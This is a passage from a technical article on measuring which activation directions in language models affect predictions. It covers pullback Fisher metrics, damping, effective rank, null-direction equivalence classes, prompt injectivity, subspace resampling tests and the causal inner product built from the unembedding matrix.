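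The right singular vectors therefore rank directions by how far the later activation moves in Euclidean distance. They are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, which is G with H replaced by the identity matrix, so the ranking does not depend on which movements change the prediction.

In the three-token example, J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Its largest singular value is 2, for the second axis, which controls the logit of "no". The table uses the same J to compare the two axes when the probability of "no" is 25% and when it is about one in a million.

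| Step of 0.1 | Movement of the final activation | ½δᵀGδ, "no" at 25% | ½δᵀGδ, "no" at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00111 |
| Second axis | 0.2 | 0.00375 | 0.00000002 |

When "no" is very unlikely, the second axis still moves the final activation twice as far as the first, but its effect on the prediction is more than 50,000 times smaller. Even when "no" has a probability of 25%, the top eigenvector of G is tilted 22.5 degrees away from the second axis, the direction that moves the final activation farthest. This is because raising "no" while slightly lowering "yes" changes the prediction more than raising "no" alone.

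Singular vectors remain useful for studying what a later layer receives, including information that the next prediction does not use. But their ranking depends on the coordinates at both layers, while the ranking from G depends only on the coordinates at the earlier layer. Any change of coordinates at the final activation leaves G the same, because the matching change in the unembedding matrix cancels it.

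### Damping brings a second geometry in

Turning a gradient q into a displacement requires the inverse of G, which does not exist if G has null directions. Nearly null directions have tiny eigenvalues, and dividing by these produces steps too large for the quadratic formula to be reliable. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number.

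Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the damped solution divides the gradient by λ + α instead of λ. This changes little when λ is much larger than α. When λ is much smaller, the divisor is close to α, so all weak directions are scaled by nearly the same factor, as they would be in Euclidean geometry. As α grows, the solution turns towards q, the direction used in ordinary gradient steering.

Damping with the identity also brings back the dependence on coordinates. If we measure output change by the squared change in the score, G is qqᵀ for each of the two equivalent networks from the start. The damped step in each network then points along that network's own gradient, (2, 1) in one and (6, 1/3) in the other, and these are different interventions, as before.

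Replacing I with a reference matrix R that changes along with the coordinates avoids this. If R is the identity in the first network, it must be the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1/9 in the second, so that every step keeps the length it had in the first. The damped step in the second network then points along (2/3, 3), which is the same change as (2, 1) in the first.

Picozzi measured how much the damped direction depends on the choice of coordinates at the final activation of Pythia-410M, an open research model with 410 million parameters. For 12 prompts, he stretched the coordinates unevenly, by factors of up to 100, and solved for the direction again. When he transformed the reference matrix to match the new coordinates, he recovered the original direction with a relative error below 10⁻¹², as the algebra guarantees. When he used the identity matrix in the new coordinates instead,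 the median relative error was 1.23 and the smallest was 0.54. An error above 1 means that the difference between the recovered and original vectors was longer than the original vector.

A matching reference makes results consistent, but researchers still have to choose one. Picozzi says that carrying the model's original identity matrix along is not a canonical choice, and mentions two alternatives: averaged output Fisher matrices and references based on the spread of activations in data. For example, the inverse covariance matrix of a model's activations adapts to a linear change of coordinates without correction, because stretching the activations also stretches their covariance.

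Wang and colleagues set the damping α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, so that multiplying every activation by the same constant does not affect the result, although stretching some directions more than others still does. Picozzi typically uses 1% of the largest eigenvalue. In GPT-2 Small the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so the median of all 768 is probably around a millionth of the largest, which makes Wang and colleagues' damping about 10,000 times weaker than Picozzi's. In the 8B models the median comes from only 50 retained eigenvalues, so α is close to the 25th largest.

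Wang and colleagues prove that damping shifts the solution by at most α‖q‖/(m(m + α)), where ‖q‖ is the gradient's length and m is the smallest positive eigenvalue. This bound guarantees a small shift only when α is much smaller than m. The median is never smaller than m, so the theorem gives no such guarantee under their rule for choosing α.

Stronger damping reduces the computation needed. If α is 1% of the largest eigenvalue of G, the largest eigenvalue of G + αI is at most 101 times the smallest, however wide the model is. The conjugate gradient method solves linear equations in this matrix using only products with it. Picozzi calculates that the method needs at most 85 iterations to reduce the relative residual to one in a million, ignoring rounding errors. That is fewer than the 140 products in the randomised method, but conjugate gradient yields a single damped direction instead of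 a ranking.

### How unevenly directions affect the output

Wang and colleagues summarise each spectrum (the full list of eigenvalues) by its effective rank. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum, compute the Shannon entropy of the result, and take its exponential. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. In the three-token example with "no" at 25%, the two nonzero eigenvalues of G are about 0.85 and 0.15, and the effective rank is about 1.5.

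The table gives their medians across 100 contexts per layer for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

| Layer | Condition number | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 million | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 71 million | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 50 million | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 49 million | 131.0 | 17.1% |

The metric becomes more uneven towards the early layers. Wang and colleagues prove that going back through one layer multiplies the metric's condition number by at most the square of the condition number of that layer's Jacobian. This bound allows unevenness to build up over many layers but doesn't guarantee that it will. The effective rank also varies widely between contexts, and at layer 9 the middle half of the values runs from 39 to 152.

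The reported distance between G and the nearest multiple of the identity is more than 97% of G's own size at every layer. This figure is less striking than it looks, because it approaches 100% for any spectrum concentrated in a small share of the dimensions. Even a matrix with 384 equal eigenvalues and 384 zeros would give 71%.

The median effective ranks of the two 8B models are between 3.2 and 6.1, at most 0.15% of the 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models concentrate their sensitivity even more than GPT-2 Small. But they calculated these values from only 50 retained eigenvalues, so the effective rank could not exceed 50, whereas two layers of GPT-2 Small exceed 100.

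The evidence for extreme concentration is better at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B than at layer 24. At layer 8, the smallest retained eigenvalue is typically about 1/12,000 of the largest. If the randomised method found the right directions, the 4,046 omitted ones together add at most about a third of the largest eigenvalue. At layer 24, the ratio is about 1/3,900, so the omitted directions could add as much as the largest eigenvalue.

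In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of H, the output Fisher matrix at the final activation, fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank between ranks 2 and 80. This pattern may not hold for G at earlier layers. In GPT-2 Small, G's eigenvalues fall more than a million-fold within a few hundred directions, whereas an inverse-rank law would produce only a 300-fold drop by the 300th. The Jacobian may cause much of this difference, but the two studies also used different contexts and ranges of ranks.

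Picozzi counts directions by their effective dimension, N(α) = Σ λ/(λ + α), where λ is a direction's eigenvalue and α is the damping. A direction contributes almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above α, exactly one half if they are equal, and almost 0 if it is far below. The count therefore depends on the damping. If eigenvalues fell in proportion to the inverse of their rank, 10 directions would have at least a tenth of the strongest eigenvalue, 100 would have at least a hundredth, and 1,000 would have at least a thousandth. GPT-2 Small has fewer than 1,000 directions, so the count has to level off. Picozzi fitted 80 curves of N(α) from ten models, and a formula that levels off fit better than an unlimited power law every time, with a median error of 0.005 against 0.081.

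### Predicting effective dimension from token probabilities

H is a sum of one term per token, pₐ(wₐ − w̄)(wₐ − w̄)ᵀ, where w̄ is again the average unembedding row. Each term has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the token's probability pₐ times the squared distance of its row wₐ from the average. If the centred rows wₐ − w̄ were all perpendicular, these values would be the eigenvalues of H. Picozzi therefore sorts them and uses them to predict the spectrum of H without computing its eigenvalues.

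The prediction fails when many rows point in similar directions. In the three-token example with "no" at 25%, the token values are about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.08, but the eigenvalues of H are 0.35 and 0.09. Both lists have the same total, but their values differ because three rows cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Picozzi found the same limitation in artificial output matrices, where the eigenvalues followed the token values' rate of decay when the rows were weakly aligned but not when they were strongly aligned.

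Real models were close enough to the favourable case. He fixed the method using Pythia and GPT-2 models, then applied it to nine models from five other families, with 64 new contexts for each. He first changed the coordinates of the final activation so that the columns of the unembedding matrix were perpendicular and of equal length. Between ranks 8 and 32, the predicted eigenvalues were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. The error in effective dimension was 2.7% to 5.2% of the full number of dimensions. Assuming equal eigenvalues with the same total gave an error at least six times as large.

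He then compared predictions from the probabilities alone with predictions that also used the rows' distances, in 14 models from seven families. The probabilities alone predicted effective dimension better in every family, but adding the distances improved the estimate of how fast the eigenvalues decay. So the number of directions that matter at the final activation depends mainly on how the model spreads its probability over tokens. This is another reason to be cautious about the low effective ranks in the 8B models, which Wang and colleagues measured in contexts where three tokens held most of the probability.

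### The detached Jacobian

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian, which differs from the ordinary Jacobian. He takes derivatives while holding the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function at their values for the current input. This makes the network linear in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the network. Multiplying the detached Jacobian by those embeddings reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, whereas multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by them does not.

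The function x · sigmoid(x), which many language models use, shows how freezing the sigmoid differs from using the true slope. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the function is 1.762. With the sigmoid frozen, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the function's value exactly. The true slope is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises with x, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182. But the true slope better predicts the effect of a small change in x. Moving x to 2.1 raises the function by 0.1093. The true slope gives an estimate of 0.1091, and the frozen one gives 0.0881.

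Computing G requires the true derivative, because G measures how the output changes when an activation changes. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is nearly exact only at the input where he computed it, not at nearby inputs. The detached Jacobian can even miss a null direction when there is normalisation. Increasing every number that enters a normalisation step by 1% leaves the step's result unchanged, but with the divisor frozen the calculation predicts a 1% increase. Freezing the attention weights also ignores any change in how much each position attends to the others.

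Exactly reconstructing the output is also a weak test by itself. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) maps x to y exactly, but it contains no information about how the network computed y from x. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's weights and attention pattern, and it describes how the model computed one particular output.

Golden found that the singular values of the frozen map from input embeddings to output are concentrated in very few directions in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", leading left singular vectors in the smallest Llama model he tested matched possible next words such as "most" and "one". The right singular vectors matched prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated tokens. Because this concentration is a property of the frozen map,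 it is not evidence that small changes to an activation affect the prediction in equally few directions.

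## Deciding which directions to discard

After ranking directions by their effect on the output, a researcher decides which ones to ignore. If the output does not depend on a direction, activations that differ only along it can be treated as the same and described with fewer numbers. For example, a network that computes the score 2x + y gives 0 for the activations (0, 0), (1, −2) and (10, −20), which all lie on one line. Each line of constant score is an equivalence class, a set of activations treated as the same, and the set of these lines is a quotient of the activation space. The score alone identifies the line, so the quotient has one dimension instead of two.

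In a deep network the classes are usually curved, and nobody can write a formula for them. But one can trace them in small steps by following the null directions of a metric.

### Zero-length curves

Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, work out when this grouping is legitimate. They put a metric without null directions on the output, pull it back to an earlier layer, and measure a curve there by adding up the pulled-back lengths of its small steps. A curve that follows null directions all the way has length zero. They put two activations in the same class when a curve of length zero joins them, and prove that all activations in a class have the same output.

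The pullback metric gives a path in the hidden layer the same length as the path its outputs trace. If the hidden path has length zero, so does the output path, and because the output metric has no null directions, the output stays constant. Conversely, if the output stays constant along a hidden path, that path has length zero.

Two activations can have the same output and still belong to different classes. A network that computes h² outputs 4 at both −2 and 2, but every path between them passes through 0, where the output is 0. Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with the Ackley function, a bumpy surface on which a single height can correspond to four separate curves, each a different class.

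The theorem requires every layer to be smooth, with a full-rank weight matrix and an activation function that has a smooth inverse. These conditions keep the rank of the metric, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero length, the same everywhere. The classes are then smooth surfaces of equal dimension, and the quotient is a smooth space with as many dimensions as the set of outputs. Benfenati and Marta note that random matrices drawn from a continuous distribution have full rank with probability one.

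*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) relaxes the smoothness condition to require only continuous first derivatives, and extends the results to residual connections, which transformers use. The theorem still does not apply at points where the Jacobian loses rank.

The analysis also covers ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and the earlier results hold inside each region, but the classes no longer all have the same dimension. For example, if the activation is (x, y, z) and the output is ReLU(3x), each positive value of x gives a flat, two-dimensional class. All activations with x at or below zero give an output of 0, so they form a single three-dimensional class.

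A computer traces a class in finite steps, so it can accidentally cross the boundary between two regions. With ReLU, checking that the rank stays constant along the curve guards against this. Leaky ReLU has a nonzero slope on both sides of its bend, so checking the rank does not detect a crossing. Benfenati and Marta therefore also stop the algorithm when the slope changes.

### Exact symmetries at the end of the network

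Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so softmax has no inverse on the full space of logits. Benfenati and Marta nevertheless list it among the activation functions that satisfy their conditions. In their 2024 paper, they calculate that the equivalence classes of a classifier with 784 input pixels and ten outputs have 784 − 10 = 774 dimensions. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, only nine can vary independently because the ten must sum to one, so at the maximum rank of nine the classes have 784 − 9 = 775 dimensions.

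Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, but in a language model this symmetry rarely gives a null direction in the final activation. A step u changes the logit of token a by wₐ · u, so wₐ · u would have to be the same for every token. In the three-token example, the unembedding rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so only u = 0 qualifies. In GPT-2 Small, the 768 components of u would have to satisfy more than 50,000 equations.

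If a null direction exists at the final activation, it is null at every point, so it is safe to ignore. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the output Fisher matrix H has the same null directions whatever the prediction, and moving any distance along one of them shifts all logits equally. In earlier layers, a direction that is null at one point may not be null at another.

Most transformers normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding, which adds a second symmetry. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for GPT-2, which subtracts the mean of the activation's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. Adding the same number to every entry therefore leaves the normalised vector unchanged, and doubling the activation leaves it almost unchanged if the variance is much larger than ε. With a variance of 1 and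 ε = 0.00001, doubling the activation enlarges the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. With a variance equal to ε, the increase would be 26%.

For the rescaling symmetry, the null direction points along the activation itself (after subtracting the mean), so it differs between inputs. A researcher can therefore remove it by discarding the activation's length, but not by deleting a fixed axis. The symmetry also fails at earlier layers. If we double the residual stream there, the next layer normalises its input and adds the same vector as before to a stream that is now twice as large. The vector then makes up a smaller share of the result, which changes the prediction.

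### From one point to a whole region

In the three-token example, the layers after h don't use its third number, h₃. Suppose they now also add either ReLU(h₃ − 1) or h₃² to the logit of "yes". The table compares these cases, starting from h₃ = 0, where "yes" has a probability of 0.5.

| Term added to the logit of "yes" | Third diagonal entry of G at h₃ = 0 | The same entry at h₃ = 0.5 | Exact KL when h₃ moves from 0 to 2 |
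|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(h₃ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| h₃² | 0 | 0.246 | 1.325 |

The metric is identical in all three networks at h₃ = 0, but deleting the third axis on that basis would be correct only in the first. The ReLU term has no effect until h₃ passes 1. The quadratic term is flat only at its minimum, and near it the KL divergence grows with the fourth power of the step, which a second-order formula misses.

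Benfenati and Marta's theorem avoids this mistake because it requires the whole curve to have length zero. With the ReLU term, the curve from h₃ = 0 to h₃ = 0.9 has length zero, but the curve from h₃ = 0 to h₃ = 2 has length of about 0.48, all from the part after h₃ = 1.

Counting null directions does not help either. Past h₃ = 1, raising h₃ by 0.1 and lowering the first number by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, so the null direction changes from (0, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, 1). Each side of the bend has exactly one null direction, but no direction is null on both sides.

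A claim that a subspace doesn't affect the output can therefore mean three things. The subspace may be null at one activation, which justifies only small steps from there. It may be null at every activation in a sample, which is equivalent to being null for the average of G over the sample, because δᵀGδ is never negative and so contributions from different activations cannot cancel. Or the output may stay the same under any move within the subspace that stays inside a finite region. Only this last property justifies deletion for inputs outside the sample. If every sampled input happens to have h₃ below 1, the ReLU example has the second property but not the third.

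*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses sampled events to decide which directions to keep. It averages JᵀJ over 8,000 events for a fixed output head that takes 256 numbers as input, ranks the eigenvectors of the average, and keeps a direction only if it reappears in an independent set of events. Repeating the analysis protects against flukes in one sample, but it can still discard a direction that matters only for inputs missing from both.

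Averaging can also hide a direction that matters on only a few inputs. If a direction's squared effect is 1 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest, its average is 0.001, the same as for a direction with a squared effect of 0.001 on every input. When deciding which directions to discard, it is therefore useful to look at the largest squared effect in the sample as well as the average.

Another common criterion is how much the activations vary. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method that first drops directions with almost no variance in the data and then drops those with no influence on the next layer. Low variance means that the activations change little along a direction, but the output may still be sensitive to changes along it. If the second number of h were the same for every sampled input, the first step would drop it, even though it affects the prediction more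 than either of the others. Dropping it is harmless when summarizing the sampled activations, but would mislead someone planning an intervention.

In GPT-2, a subspace that appears useless has a function. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix fall almost to zero around the 755th of 768, so moving the normalised activation along the last dozen or so directions hardly changes any logit. Yet the model has "entropy neurons" that write almost exclusively into this subspace. By adding length there, they increase the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks the activation's other components and makes the prediction less certain. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that intervening on one such neuron raised the entropy of the prediction but left the ranking of the tokens largely unchanged.

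Suppose the part of an activation outside the unembedding's near-null subspace has length 3, and the part inside it grows from 0 to 4. The total length grows from 3 to 5, so normalisation shrinks the logits to 60% of their former size. Between two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the probability of the more likely one falls from 88% to 77%. As in the quadratic example, a step of 0.1 into the subspace shrinks the logits by only 0.06% if the activation has no component there yet, but by 1.6% if that component already has length 4. A metric computed through the normalisation would detect the second effect, while an analysis of the unembedding matrix alone would miss both.

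Researchers have to test a near-null subspace before discarding it, because only some of what it contains matters. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied features found by a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to write an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Some features in the near-null subspace affected entropy much more than randomly chosen features did, while removing others had a negligible effect.

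### Do different prompts ever share an activation?

Even with the right region, exact grouping could merge almost nothing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different activation at the last token. A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.

In the proof, the two prompts are fixed, and the squared distance between their activations is a function of the model's weights. With the usual smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which random initial weights have zero probability of landing on. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts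 different activations. Any finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't change this probability, because the updates do not map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token activation in any layer of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no identical activations. Their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error from GPT-2 Small's activations at every position in one layer.

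The theorem covers only activations, but if the unembedding matrix has no null directions, different activations would also produce different predictions. Picozzi cites work that reconstructs much of a prompt from the next-token distribution alone. If every prompt leads to a slightly different prediction, grouping activations by exact output puts each prompt in its own group.

The metric can still have null directions, because the theorem covers only prompts, which form a discrete set. Moving along a null direction is continuous movement through activation space, and no prompt produces most of the points in that space. In the first toy network, the score 2x + y is injective on the set of activations P, Q and R because it takes a different value at each, yet (1, −2) is a null direction everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues also point out that parts of a transformer, such as normalisation, are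 not injective on the whole space.

Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that different prompts produce activations that are far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. The test treated activations as distinct if their Euclidean distance was above 10⁻⁶, whether or not the difference noticeably affected the prediction. Researchers usually want to merge activations that produce nearly the same output, which requires a threshold.

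Applying a threshold to pairs of activations does not sort them into classes, because small differences can add up to a large one. In the three-token example, moving 0.1 along the first axis causes a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats, so a threshold of 0.002 would merge the two activations. Over ten such steps, each activation would be merged with the next, although the first and last are 0.12 nats apart. Discarding a fixed subspace avoids this problem. Two activations then count as the same when their difference lies in the subspace, and the sum of any such differences also lies in the subspace. The threshold determines how large the subspace may be.

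### Setting the threshold in nats

Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so any numerical method needs a cutoff even to find null directions. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) introduced an algorithm that starts from an input, takes a small step along a null direction, recomputes the metric and repeats. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applied this algorithm to transformers and noted that rounding can make some eigenvalues negative.

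One of their tests used BERT, a language model, trained to detect hate speech. They took 1,000 steps from each of eight sentences, altering the input embeddings, and then decoded the results into replacement words. The probability of the original class stayed roughly constant, although some of the new sentences changed class. This probability also stayed higher than when they moved along directions with nonzero eigenvalues, but their default step in those directions is twice as long, which may explain part of the gap. Decoding also adds error, because replacing an embedding with a real word moves it off the computed curve.

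An eigenvalue λ by itself is a poor basis for a cutoff, because activations may differ by much more or much less than one unit along its eigenvector. A difference of size s has an estimated effect of λs²/2 nats. If λ is 0.02 and two typical inputs differ by 0.5 along the direction, the effect is 0.0025 nats. If λ is only 0.0001 but typical inputs differ by 20, the effect is 0.02 nats, which is eight times as large despite the smaller eigenvalue. This is realistic because the near-null subspace of the unembedding contains a substantial part of the residual stream's norm, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* notes.

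To account for natural size, one can first rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. The difference between two independently chosen inputs then has a mean square of 2 along each axis, so each eigenvalue of the rescaled metric is the expected KL divergence, in nats, from swapping that component between inputs. One can then discard directions, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, until the discarded eigenvalues sum to a chosen limit. The limit has to cover the whole discarded subspace because small effects add up, and 500 directions at 0.0001 nats each total 0.05 nats. Directions in which the data barely vary need separate treatment, since rescaling gives them small eigenvalues even if the output is sensitive to them.

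Translating nats into probabilities makes it easier to choose the budget. The table shows how high a token's probability can rise from 50% at each level of KL divergence, if the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

| KL divergence (nats) | New probability of a token that started at 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 57.0% |
| 0.1 | 71.3% |

Pinsker's inequality implies that at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, no token's probability can change by more than about 7 percentage points. Relative changes can still be very large. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand produces a divergence of only about 0.001 nats, so a researcher who cares about a rare output should set a separate limit on its probability.

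These estimates only produce a shortlist, because they assume that G is the same at every input and that the quadratic formula still holds for changes as large as the distance between two natural activations.

### Testing a subspace by resampling

A direct test replaces the discarded part of an activation with the same part from another input. The researcher chooses the subspace on one set of inputs and tests it on a fresh set. For each test activation h, they draw a donor activation h′ from the same layer and form

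h̃ = h + P(h′ − h)

where P is the projection onto the discarded subspace. They then run the remaining layers on h and on h̃ and compute the exact KL divergence between the two predictions. If the subspace is irrelevant, the divergence is close to zero for every pair.

Taking the replacement from a donor keeps the change at a natural size. Setting the component to zero would be simpler, but may give it a value the model never produces. Replacing the whole component at once also preserves the relationships among the discarded directions and includes their joint effects, which testing each direction separately would miss.

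Suppose that in the network with the ReLU term, h₃ is 0 for 90% of inputs and 2 for the rest, while the other two numbers are always the same. The metric computed at h₃ = 0 doesn't show that h₃ matters. Resampling does, because 18% of random pairs contain both values. Replacing 0 with 2 changes the output by 0.120 nats, and replacing 2 with 0 changes it by 0.111 nats. The other 82% of pairs produce no change, so the mean is only 0.021 nats. The mean should therefore be reported with the upper percentiles, the largest value, and the inputs that produced them.

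The researcher should compare the KL from resampling the discarded directions with the KL from resampling a random subspace that carries the same share of the activations' variance. This indicates how much KL an arbitrary choice would cause. Resampling the kept directions instead should change the prediction a great deal. If it doesn't, the model's predictions on the test inputs may be too similar for the test to be informative. If effects on later text matter, the researcher should also measure KL at later positions.

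The discarded subspace alone does not determine how the projection P splits an activation into a discarded part and a kept part, because the split also depends on which directions are kept. With perpendicular projection, the split depends on the coordinates. Choosing the kept directions so that the two parts are uncorrelated in the data gives the same split after any linear change of coordinates. The choice makes no difference if the discarded subspace is exactly irrelevant, but it can change the measured KL if the subspace is only approximately irrelevant.

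Resampling can also create combinations that no real input would produce. For example, it might combine the kept part of an activation from a French sentence with the discarded part of one from computer code. A large KL may then result from the unnatural mixture. Restricting donors to inputs whose kept parts are similar to the original's makes the combinations more realistic but narrows the range of values the test covers.

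## Inner products built from the unembedding matrix

Using G requires recomputing it for every activation, so using one matrix for the whole model takes less computation. The best-known such matrix comes from work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts such as gender or language as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) builds this matrix from the unembedding rows to make unrelated concepts perpendicular. The matrix is closely related to the output Fisher matrix H.

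### Concepts as pairs of tokens

Park, Choe and Veitch define a binary concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender is separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because both determine the word's language.

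Subtracting the unembedding row of "king" from that of "queen" gives a covector. Multiplying it by the final activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If the linear representation hypothesis holds, every pair for a concept gives the same direction, called the concept's unembedding direction. A trained probe can have a different direction because it can pick up correlated concepts. For example, if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender, but the unembedding direction would not.

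A vector added to an activation to steer the model toward a concept should raise the log-odds of that concept and leave those of every separable concept unchanged. Finding the vector's direction from prompts would require pairs of prompts whose predictions differ only in the target concept, and such pairs are rare.

A model with four tokens and two numbers in its final activation shows why the unembedding direction does not do this job by itself.

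| Token | Unembedding row |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

The gender direction is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language direction is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

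### Making separable concepts perpendicular

A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. The Euclidean inner product is not causal in the example, because the gender and language directions are 45 degrees apart under it.

Suppose uᵀKv is a causal inner product of two unembedding directions u and v. Then Ku is the steering direction for the concept u, because its dot product with u, uᵀKu, is positive and its dot product with any v separable from u is zero. The proof requires enough separable concepts to rule out every other direction. Multiplying by K is the conversion from covector to displacement described earlier, and here the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular determines the metric.

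Finding K by collecting thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park, Choe and Veitch assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption they can use K = Σ⁻¹, which gives the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with every token weighted equally.

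In the example, Σ has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The inner product of gender and language is now zero. Multiplying the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

The result assumes that a causal inner product exists and that every pair for a concept gives the same direction. It also assumes that the concept's value can be read from the next token, and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as the activation has dimensions, with directions that span the space. LLaMA-2-7B would need 4,096 such concepts, and the experiments on it examined 27.

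Making d concepts perpendicular still does not determine a unique inner product. For activations with d numbers, the symmetric matrix that defines the inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and perpendicularity imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d free numbers, which set the lengths of the concept directions. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing these numbers and take the simplest option.

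In the four-token model, gender and language can each be given any length. This choice doesn't change the steering direction of either concept, but it does change other comparisons, such as the angle between gender and the combined change from "king" to "reine". That angle is 45 degrees if the two concepts have equal length, and about 18 degrees if gender is three times as long as language.

Σ solves the coordinate problem at the final activation because it changes along with the unembedding rows. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

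### The test on LLaMA-2

The original experiment used 27 concepts, of which 22 came from a standard set of word analogies, four were pairs of languages and one was a contrast between common and uncommon words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single tokens. The researchers averaged the differences within each concept and checked whether a pair left out of the average pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

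Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under Σ⁻¹. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

They then added Σ⁻¹u for gender to the final activation in 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. After "Long live the", a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" was still second to "woman" even at a strength of 0.4. The log-odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same.

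These results are not fully independent. The only step after the intervention is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, so adding Σ⁻¹u changes the log-odds of another concept v by vᵀΣ⁻¹u in every context. The researchers had already used this inner product to show that the two concepts are nearly perpendicular. They also checked that the effects of the gender and language steering directions on the logits were uncorrelated across the vocabulary, but for normalised directions this correlation is also vᵀΣ⁻¹u.

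In a test on Wikipedia text, the French-to-Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish contexts, while the gender direction did not. This is separate evidence for the concept directions, but it does not show that Σ is the right matrix, because the test uses Σ only to set the scale.

Comparing the Σ⁻¹ inner product with the Euclidean one gave mixed results. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product, which surprised the researchers. Σ⁻¹ did better on some concepts, such as the contrast between common and uncommon words. In Google's Gemma-2B, the Σ⁻¹ inner product reflected the concepts' meanings, but the Euclidean one did not.

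### The Fisher matrix of a uniform prediction

The link between Σ and the output Fisher matrix is derived from the two definitions. The unembedding directions u and v convert to the displacements Σ⁻¹u and Σ⁻¹v. For the inner product of these displacements to equal uᵀΣ⁻¹v, its matrix must be Σ, because uᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹v = uᵀΣ⁻¹v. The matching inner product of two displacements Δ and Δ′ in the final activation is therefore ΔᵀΣΔ′.

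Σ differs from H only in weighting every token equally instead of by its predicted probability, so the two are equal when the prediction is uniform, for example when the final activation is zero. The causal inner product therefore uses the value H takes at a uniform prediction and keeps it fixed as the prediction changes.

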